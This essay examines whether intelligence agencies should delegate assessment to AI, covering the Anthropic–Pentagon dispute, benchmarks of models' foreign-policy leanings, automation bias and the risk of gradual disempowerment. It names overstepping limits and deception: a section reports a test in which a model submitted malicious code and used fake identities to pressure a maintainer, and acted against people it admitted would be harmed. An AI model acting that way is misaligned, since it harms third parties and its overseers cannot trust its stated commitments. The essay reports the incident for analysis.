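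*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that planted false material will make human agents more valuable. Mulligan imagines a country that hides each day's important telephone calls among ten times as many convincing AI-generated ones. Interception would capture every call but couldn't show which were real. An agent inside the government might know that a call had taken place but not what was said, so an intelligence service would need both the agent and the intercepts. Mulligan also expects that services will still need agents to learn some things that technical collection can't reach, including what foreign leaders intend.

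Mulligan used to recruit and run agents for the CIA, so his conclusion isn't surprising, but he is frank about the weaknesses of human sources. An agent who has lost access, or wants more money, can now use a language model to invent plausible reports and produce photographs to support them. Curveball misled the CIA without such help, and Pujol could invent his 27 colleagues much more easily today. Mulligan thinks AI can also help expose fabricators, for example by checking whether agents really work where they say they do.

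Even if he is right, the argument shows only that a government needs people to collect intelligence. It could keep all its spies and still leave assessment entirely to AI, by sending their reports to an AI system and passing the system's assessments to the prime minister without anyone reading them first. The system would receive the agents' knowledge as text, along with the case officers' doubts about the agents, if the officers wrote those doubts down.

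The more modest case for human assessors is that an adversary will find it harder to rehearse a deception against an analyst it has never met. A person who has worked on Country A for 20 years may ask why its navy suddenly became so careless on the radio. An AI system can check every intercept for such anomalies, and will probably do so more consistently than a tired analyst. However, an adversary with the same model can adjust the faked carelessness until the model no longer flags it. Intelligence services are likely to find this persuasive, since many of them run deceptions and know how much easier the work is when they can see the target's reaction in advance.

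## The Anthropic dispute and dependence on private suppliers

A government that uses an AI system for intelligence assessment depends on the company that supplies it. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out products from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, after it refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use them. Neither limit concerned the assessment of foreign governments, but a Pentagon office that relied on Claude for its assessments would still have had only about six months to replace it.

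### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of a later court opinion, describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

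In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Trump then issued his order, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a product from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

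Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government. The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might do later. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, cited the company's ability to alter the model and its safeguards. He also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software.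 Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, as a court brief from Anthropic (2026) explains, so the company had to fight two cases.

| | Case in San Francisco | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
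| Main ruling | 27 August: judge strikes it down | 25 September: judges uphold it, 2 to 1 |
| Early December | Blocked, with an appeal expected | In force, with a request for a rehearing apparently undecided |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

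The majority in Washington held that a supplier can be a risk if it alters a product to make it refuse some function, even with good motives. The lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

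On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion applies to the Pentagon's systems, which should include those of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, both part of the Pentagon. The CIA isn't, and can still use Claude.

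The government has found it hard to do without Anthropic. In May, while its lawyers were defending the designation in court, officials were working out how to use the company's Mythos model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### What a supplier can do to an assessment

On 9 April the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that Ellis didn't single out Anthropic and that the CIA wants to spread its work across several suppliers. Ellis was warning about companies' decisions, but the government ordered Claude's removal from the Pentagon; Anthropic didn't withdraw it. An office that depended on the model would have lost it whichever of them made the decision.

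A supplier can restrict a model, withdraw it or change it. An office would usually notice a restriction, because the model would not answer. It would certainly notice a withdrawal, and the damage would depend on which analysts it still employed. An office with ten analysts on Country A could go back to writing its own papers about the patrol boats. An office that had dismissed them would have 180 days to install and test another model, and it couldn't recruit, clear and train ten specialists in that time.

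A change in the software is harder to notice. Suppose the supplier releases a new version, and the estimated chance of a blockade rises from 45 to 60 per cent on the same files, moving the judgement from "realistic possibility" to "likely" on the British scale. Only the software has changed, but the prime minister will naturally think that something has happened in Country A.

The office can prevent this by running both versions on the same files for a few months, as statisticians do with old and new methods of calculating a price index before they switch. It can then tell readers how much of a change comes from the model. But the office needs continued access to the old version, which a supplier may have retired, and somebody has to decide which version's results to accept.

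### How far models differ on foreign policy

Switching to another company's model can make a large difference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and shuffled the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

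Two Chinese models, GLM and ERNIE, recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 23 per cent and 8 per cent of their answers about crises, respectively. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. All but one of the 28 possible pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain, so an office that switched suppliers would very probably get different advice in a crisis.

Models that were restrained on one subject were not always restrained on another, so an office can't simply choose a cautious supplier. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises and never recommended using a nuclear weapon, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The models almost always answered no when asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, so no two differed significantly on that question.

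The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent some runs recommended a nuclear option while others didn't. An office comparing two suppliers would therefore need about 90 independent questions for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 8 and 23 per cent. It could ask those in an afternoon, but finding out which model gives better judgements could take years because the office has to wait for events.

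These results are limited evidence about intelligence assessment, because the models recommended what a government should do, whereas an assessment usually judges what another government will do. A model that recommends threats too readily might still predict them accurately. Jensen and colleagues also had no correct or human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they note that some differences between countries may be reasonable, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

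*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) comes closer to testing assessment because it compares models with what governments actually did. It uses 722 records from the UN Security Council. In one of its five tests, four models voted as each permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that the Council hadn't adopted, and the study compared these votes with the real ones. Across the tests as a whole, the models made China and Russia look more obstructive than the study's baselines did, and Britain, France and the United States more supportive.

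One of the five tests is weak evidence of bias. The researchers told the models that a resolution the Council had adopted had instead been vetoed, and asked who had vetoed it. The models mostly named Russia, which is a sensible guess given how often Russia uses its veto. The comparison with real votes is more convincing. The models were small or old, but all four, including the Chinese model Qwen, leaned the same way overall, and changing suppliers wouldn't correct an error that all the suppliers share.

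Test results also go out of date. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on 400 scenarios, which became 66,473 questions with the countries filled in. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models advised the United States and Britain to use it more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States. The two benchmarks used different questions and models, so their findings don't contradict each other, but an intelligence service couldn't have predicted the second result from the first.

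A model's results also depend on the form of the test. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models escalated over several turns on a scale where 725 means an expanded nuclear campaign and 1,000 means strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median level rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude's stayed at around 850 with or without a deadline, despite its restraint in the single-question benchmark. An assessment office would have to test a model on the kind of work the office does, under the time pressure of a real crisis.

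### Doubts about how the models behave

A supplier may not be able to predict its own model's behaviour either. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well several models could hack, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

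The institute reviewed 122 runs and found that in 10 of them, models had acted against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and an OpenAI model took the other two.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

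Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also pointed out that the model was deliberately running without its cyber safeguards. The institute accepted that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

An assessment system has no reason to attack a software project, and one that can only read files and write text would have little opportunity. The mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its actions is more worrying for an intelligence service. A model might answer correctly that it must not present a guess as a confirmed report, then present one that way in a long paper. The service would have to check the model's finished work against the files as well as asking it about the rules.

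### Several suppliers, open weights or a state-built model

Using several suppliers, as the CIA plans to, is the easiest remedy. Running each paper through three models costs roughly three times as much as running it through one, but the computing is still fairly cheap. Testing costs more, because if three suppliers each release three new versions a year, the office has to test nine versions a year on its own questions. Any country with a well-funded intelligence service could afford this, but most of the strongest suppliers are American. Even if Britain or Australia used three suppliers, the US government might be able to stop all the sales.

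In the United States, the Washington ruling could make suppliers more alike. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If every supplier accepts the same terms, the government is better protected against refusals. But a company that fears designation might hesitate to tell the government that its own model isn't good enough for a task.

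The second remedy is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the file of numbers the model has learned, so that anyone can run a copy. Nobody can switch off or secretly update a copy on a government's own computers, and a later inquiry could rerun it. The developer's licence may still restrict its use. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use and espionage until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies.

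As a rough illustration, ten suitable servers at $400,000 each and 15 engineers at $200,000 a year would cost $7 million in the first year, before buildings and electricity. Many medium-sized countries could pay that, but they would get a somewhat weaker model and would have to replace it regularly or let it fall behind. The best open-weight models are Chinese, which is a concern for an intelligence service that writes about China. The service could test such a model's foreign policy leanings, as CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* did with DeepSeek, but no test can rule out a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior.

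A government could also build its own model. Suppose it wants to train one with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is on the scale of leading commercial models. A modern AI chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Experiments, failed attempts, data and salaries could easily cost several times as much, and the government would have to keep spending to stay up to date.

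If the total came to $1 billion a year, it would be less than 2 per cent of what the United States spends on national intelligence. China could afford it too. Britain's three main agencies together cost a few billion pounds a year, so the same sum would be a very large commitment for them. Smaller countries can build more modest models. Swiss public institutions released one called Apertus in 2025, but it was well behind the leading commercial systems. Several allies could split the cost of a better one, but they would then all be exposed to its mistakes.

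A state-built model would free the government from a company's terms. It would also give officials control over the training, including officials who want a particular answer about Venezuela. Government researchers would find it as hard as Anthropic and OpenAI do to make a model behave as intended.

Analysts are cheap compared with any of this. Thirty of them at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, and no supplier could withdraw them. Even a government that preferred its AI's judgement would have a good reason to keep them in case it lost access to the model. They would need to keep writing some assessments themselves, because people who had spent five years approving drafts might not be able to take over.

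## The CIA's plans and a worked example of partial delegation

The CIA plans to keep its analysts and give them AI help at every stage. In a speech on 9 April 2026, deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expected all of the agency's analytic software to include AI "coworkers" within a couple of years. Within a decade, according to Defense One, officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the agency would treat AI tools as an "autonomous mission partner".

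### The first AI-generated report

The CIA hasn't said what the report was about, who checked it or whether anyone used it. Accounts differ on how much people were involved. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim, in its headline. Politico's article, which the blog Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), calls the report "autonomous". The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the non-profit that hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. None of the three quotes Ellis using those words, so each description may be the writer's own.

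Even "autonomous" describes only how the report was written. An officer could have read and approved it before it was sent to anyone, so Ellis's disclosure fits any step from 2 to 5 on the scale of delegation.

The report may not have been an assessment. *The Silent Revolution* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026), written by someone who attended the speech, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs agents. If the report came from that directorate, it probably passed on what a source had said, without judging what a foreign leader would do. The other accounts don't mention the directorate, and Politico's treats the report as part of the CIA's analytic work.

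Describing the CIA's plans for AI coworkers, Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help them draft key judgements, edit their text and compare it with the agency's standards. But drafting a key judgement is a large part of the thinking, so an office that lets AI do it can move from step 2 to step 3 without anyone noticing.

Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico's article describes these as projects the agency tested, such as translation and processing large datasets, so the figure doesn't show how many tools analysts use or how many of those tools are involved in making judgements.

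Ellis's director, John Ratcliffe, has since promised that people will stay in charge. In his June speech, published as the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), he said that "only people can decide which path to follow" and committed the agency to taking "smart risks" rather than waiting for a risk-free approach. Before he took over, the CIA could take 24 months to buy a technology for the whole agency and at least nine more to check its security. He wants to complete most purchases within six months. That may be sensible for translation software, but a record of forecasts on real national questions takes years to build, so the agency will be using each new system long before it knows how good the system's judgment is.

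The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, has made a similar promise, though about checking that it complies with the law. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that using AI "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", according to Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*. A conclusion drawn from a legal intercept can still be wrong. Kosiba also said that AI should enhance analysts and that no model could replace their creative thinking, as GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports.

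At the same event William Adkins, the second most senior official at the agency that runs American spy satellites, said "we don't have enough humans to go through all this" data. An agency that can't find enough people to look at its images will also struggle to find enough to triple-check AI's analysis of them. The NSA's cybersecurity chief nevertheless said in September that AI would greatly speed up tasks that now take days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

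### Proposals in the CIA's journal

*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, has published more ambitious ideas. Its contributors speak only for themselves, but many have worked in the agencies.

Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, expect three phases. AI begins as a tool that automates repetitive work while officers verify its output. It then becomes a collaborator that combines sources and suggests ideas, with officers choosing which hypotheses to pursue. In the last phase it is a "strategic partner", and people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. People formally remain in charge throughout, but in the last phase AI also finds and exploits opportunities to influence adversaries by itself. A system that tries to change what Country A does and also judges what Country A will do would be evaluating the effects of its own actions.

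Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more impatient. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he proposes six forms of intelligence work built around software and warns that without change the American services could become obsolete before they notice.

Supporters of full delegation might get more help from *AI and Expertise*, in which Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as something leaders have always delegated. A president can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so an intelligence service watches that government and interprets what it finds. It follows that leaders don't need to personally understand everything they act on, since they never have. But this doesn't settle whom they should delegate to, and a president can trust a service partly because its officers may later have to explain themselves.

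Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, gives the most useful warning for an office planning to share its work with AI. He argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that software which rewards speed and easily readable results can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Nobody intends this, and it rarely produces an immediate error, so an office's judgment could worsen for several years while all its papers looked fine.

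### One estimate from start to finish

In the following invented case, a prime minister asks whether Country A will blockade Country B's main port within the next twelve months. The assessment office has a capable AI system and 40,000 reports that might be relevant. The office divides the work so that people make all the judgements, which puts it at step 2 on the scale of delegation, although the AI also provides a second opinion.

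| Stage | What AI does | What a named person does | What the office records | Hours of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Lists borderline cases | The lead analyst fixes the wording | The wording, and the definitions the analyst rejected | 4 |
| Search | Keeps 1,000 reports and discards 39,000 | Analysts read the 1,000 and a random 300 of the discards | How AI ranked every report, and what the check found | 43 |
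| Sources | Traces reports to their origins and finds old warnings | A source officer rings the people who run the agents | Every call, including doubts nobody had written down | 12 |
| Judgement | Makes a forecast that the analysts can't yet see | Three analysts write separate forecasts, then the lead analyst decides | All the forecasts and reasons, in order | 15 |
| Draft | Writes the paper from the agreed judgements | The lead analyst corrects it | Every version, the instructions to the AI, and who or what wrote each passage | 10 |
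| Citations | Flags weak ones | An analyst who didn't work on the draft opens all 60 | The result for each citation | 4 |
| Challenge | Argues for the opposite conclusion | Eight officials from other departments discuss the draft | Objections, replies and dissents | 24 |
| Approval | Nothing | The head of the office signs | The name, the time spent, and copies of the model and files | 2 |

The whole estimate takes 114 hours of people's time. Reading all 40,000 reports at two minutes each would take one analyst 1,333 hours, or about eight months. AI therefore makes a thorough search possible where people alone would have to skip most of the material.

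The question needs a careful definition of "blockade". For example, the definition has to make clear whether it covers Country A's navy inspecting every ship and delaying each one by two days. AI is good at producing such cases. But the lead analyst has to find out that the prime minister is asking because of the tankers before deciding that a blockade means stopping at least half of the port's normal traffic for a week.

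At the search stage, the analysts find nothing relevant in the 300 discarded reports they check. If a share *p* of all the discards were relevant, the chance of finding none in a random 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01. The office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the 39,000 discards are relevant, but the search could still have missed about 390 relevant reports.

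If 600 of the 1,000 reports the AI kept are relevant, in the worst case it found only 600 of 990 relevant reports, or 61 per cent. Lowering the upper limit on missed reports from 390 to 39 would mean reading about 3,000 discarded reports, which would take 100 hours. If a single discarded report contained the decisive evidence, the chance that the sample of 300 would include it is less than 1 per cent.

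Analysts should therefore supplement the random check with targeted ones. They can read the discards that a second model would have kept, and everything from sources close to Country A's president. They can also mix in 50 old reports they know are relevant. If AI keeps all 50, it probably misses at most about 6 per cent of similar reports, though it could still miss a new kind of evidence.

The separate forecasts are the most important part of the arrangement. The three analysts put the chance of a blockade at 25, 35 and 40 per cent, and AI puts it at 63 per cent. When the analysts and AI compare reasons, it emerges that AI started at 30 per cent and treated the order cancelling naval leave as four times as probable if a blockade was coming. The naval analyst remembers that Country A cancels leave before its annual exercise. AI searches the archive and finds that it did so in five of the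 last six years, with no blockade in any of them. Even if leave would certainly be cancelled before a blockade, the order is then only 1 ÷ (5/6) = 1.2 times as probable when one is coming. With this correction, the order raises the odds from 0.43 to only 0.51, and AI's forecast falls to 34 per cent.

In a real office, AI might just as easily account for an exercise that all three analysts had forgotten. Either way, the difference between the forecasts reveals the error, and the forecasts might not have differed if the analysts had seen 63 per cent first. The lead analyst settles on "unlikely", with low confidence because one agent supplies most of the evidence about the president. The foreign ministry's official thinks the chance is about even, and the paper includes that dissent.

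Checking sixty citations at four minutes each takes four hours. An analyst has to open each report, confirm that it supports the sentence, and make sure that "the agent thinks" hasn't become "the president has decided" in the draft. A busy office might check only 15 of the 60. If three of the citations were wrong, it would miss all three about 41 per cent of the time. The full check is worth four hours for a paper that may affect whether tankers change course.

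The records go well beyond what offices normally keep. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the biases they allowed for usually don't accompany the finished document, and argues that AI makes it practical to record them all. Such records would greatly help an inquiry, but they could also make analysts timid. Tulsi Gabbard's team reportedly wanted to search intelligence staff's chat logs for signs of disloyalty, and an analyst who remembers that may hesitate to record the hypothesis that the president is wrong. The office would have to keep these records where its political masters couldn't browse them.

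### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The head of the office spends two hours on the paper before signing it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this signature alone would be a weak safeguard.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had a computer aid that usually told them when they needed to respond. Students with the aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the other instruments clearly contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed the recommendation.

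Expertise helps people resist AI's mistakes, but only partly. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each scan, which they believed came from AI, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

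Better AI may make people check its work less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI tools of different quality to help them assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with the better tool put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. The same could happen to the CIA's analysts, who will probably have very good tools.

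None of these people were writing intelligence assessments, and an analyst with weeks to think has advantages over a student watching gauges. But the results come from several kinds of work, so an office would be rash to assume that its own staff are different.

Some obvious remedies don't work well. In a later cockpit study, Skitka and colleagues found that two people were as likely as one to miss events the computer hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing omissions. For the blockade estimate, this means a second signature would add little, and reviewers are least likely to notice when the draft omits a relevant report.

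Making people think before they see an AI's answer works better than explaining the answer to them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on its wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. They still followed some wrong suggestions, and they disliked the designs that helped them most. An office that chooses a system by asking analysts which one they prefer may therefore get one that does less to prevent overreliance.

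Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports making a named person accountable for each stage, such as the analyst who checks the citations, because an official with only a vague responsibility for the whole assessment has less reason to open any particular report.

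Reviewers also need to find mistakes from time to time, or they start to miss more of them. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by projecting fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens. An assessment office could plant false citations and misreadings of reports in its drafts, keep a list of them, and remove any that reviewers missed before it issued the paper.

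Planted errors also help measure what share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 60 and 86 per cent. If they also find six real errors in the same papers, there were probably about eight, and they missed two. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, but the real ones may be harder to spot when they come from a model that writes very plausibly.

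### Loss of skill

Even a diligent reviewer needs to know how to do the work. Budzyń and colleagues looked for signs of lost skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months after it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed, but the fall is large for such a short time.

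Beginners may never learn the skill. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam where nobody could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results.

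Young analysts used to learn about Country A by reading hundreds of reports and having senior colleagues criticize their drafts. If AI reads the reports and writes the drafts, the office will have to arrange that training deliberately. It could give junior analysts a system that offers hints, and have every analyst write about one paper in five without AI. This would look inefficient until the office needed someone who could tell that the AI was wrong.

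### Pressure to remove the checks

People's work takes up almost all of the 114 hours in the blockade example. If AI becomes ten times faster, the estimate will still take 114 hours, because the AI's share was already only minutes. A manager who wants the paper sooner can only reduce the work people do.

The easiest steps to cut are the check of discarded reports, the separate forecasts and the citation check, which together take 29 hours, a quarter of the total. Without them, the finished paper would look the same and usually reach the same conclusion. This makes Edmondson's point about the lack of immediate error especially worrying, because the manager might skip these steps for years before seeing a mistake that they would have caught.

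Cost is a weak reason to skip steps on a major estimate. At $100 an hour, the full procedure costs $11,400, far less than sending one tanker the wrong way. But an office that used it for 50 papers a day would need more than 700 analysts working eight-hour days. In practice, the office would keep the full procedure for a handful of important estimates and let AI write the rest, with a quick look from an official. Leaders see far more routine papers than major estimates, so most of what they read would have had little human checking, even though the office could truthfully describe its careful procedure to Parliament.

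Leaders may also stop waiting for written assessments. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes policymakers starting to put questions to AI platforms directly. It argues that trusted analytic judgement becomes more valuable as information moves faster. Even if that is true, leaders may not use that judgement, because a prime minister who can get an answer in a minute will be tempted to treat the estimate that arrives two weeks later as a formality.

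### Rivals

Officials mostly cite China to justify the hurry. Ellis said China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, according to Legal Tech Monitor. Grunspan and colleagues warn of being "outpaced by adversaries who are more adaptable".

Speed can decide a cyber attack, but it matters much less for a twelve-month estimate. If Beijing gets its answer about the blockade in five minutes and London takes two weeks, London has lost very little, because fifty weeks remain. Skipping the citation check wouldn't make London's answer more accurate. A crisis in which A's boats have already left harbour is a harder case, because an answer within the hour may be more useful than a better one tomorrow. But the American and British systems both already have a fast route for such papers, which a named official produces, and AI could help that official without replacing them.

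Governments also can't see how well a rival's assessments work, so they may race to match an advantage that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States had actually been ahead, and by September 1961 better intelligence had cut the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. A rumour that China had replaced its analysts with AI and was producing excellent assessments would be at least as hard to check.

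The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that China's armed forces were probably already adapting language models for intelligence work. That is partial delegation, much like the CIA's. The Communist Party has its own reasons to keep officials it can promote and punish. However, if it did hand assessment over to AI, outsiders might not hear about it for years.

Competition has nevertheless begun to loosen rules in a related field. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Bloomberg News, reports that the Pentagon revised its principles in June to open the way for AI to initiate action in selecting battle targets, with people monitoring it. Until then, people had taken the first step. Officials could say that both arrangements keep people involved, but monitoring a machine that has already started is a much smaller role. The CIA could make a similar change in assessment and still keep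 Ellis's promise that "human beings" will make the "key decisions", because the agency decides which decisions are key.

### Gradual displacement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a general reason to expect this kind of drift. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need people to run. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep them reasonably content. Officials can also refuse to carry out a bad order. As AI takes over the work, the state needs people less and has less reason to listen to them. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and those who hold back risk falling behind. People could lose most of their influence without any AI system rebelling or any government choosing that result.

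This could happen in the blockade office. In the first year, all the analysts write their own forecasts. In the second, a manager notices that the AI's forecasts were slightly better and makes the analysts' optional. By the fourth, few analysts have had enough practice to disagree with the system, so they find nothing to challenge in the challenge meetings, which are reduced to an exchange of emails. By the sixth, the head of the office is signing forty papers a day. The office has moved to AI-only assessment through a series of defensible management decisions, without any minister approving the change.

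One reply is that rules can stop such a drift for a long time. Airliners have had capable autopilots for decades, and airlines would save money with one pilot in the cockpit, yet regulators still require two on large passenger flights. The comparison is imperfect because most bad assessments stay secret, unlike plane crashes, so an intelligence office would face much less public pressure to keep humans involved.

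AI can replace the analysts who write intelligence assessments, but it can also help the people who check them. A parliamentary committee with six staff could use it to re-examine a 140-page estimate in an afternoon, if the government gave the committee the files. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably add that a government has less reason to hand over the files once it no longer needs its analysts' cooperation.

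Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI systems will reliably do what citizens and their leaders want, as the AI Security Institute warned. If someone could, there would be a good case for the more radical objection that displacement may do no harm, because it wouldn't matter much who wrote the papers. But even a perfectly obedient system would obey whoever controlled it, and the Venezuela dispute showed why that person shouldn't also control what the intelligence services conclude.

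The theory is also too general to predict how quickly any one office will change. A few dozen major estimates a year cost so little that competition doesn't force a government to automate them fully, and the politicians who rely on them have selfish reasons to keep a person's name on each one. A gradual shift to full automation seems much more likely for the daily intelligence papers, because there are many of them and nobody outside the office is watching.

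An office couldn't detect the drift from the rejection rate alone. Suppose reviewers rejected 12 per cent of AI drafts in the first year and 2 per cent in the third. The AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The office could find out by counting how many of the planted errors reviewers catch. If they still catch 30 out of 40, the drafts have probably got better. If they catch 11, the office has moved most of the way to AI-only assessment, even though its rules haven't changed.
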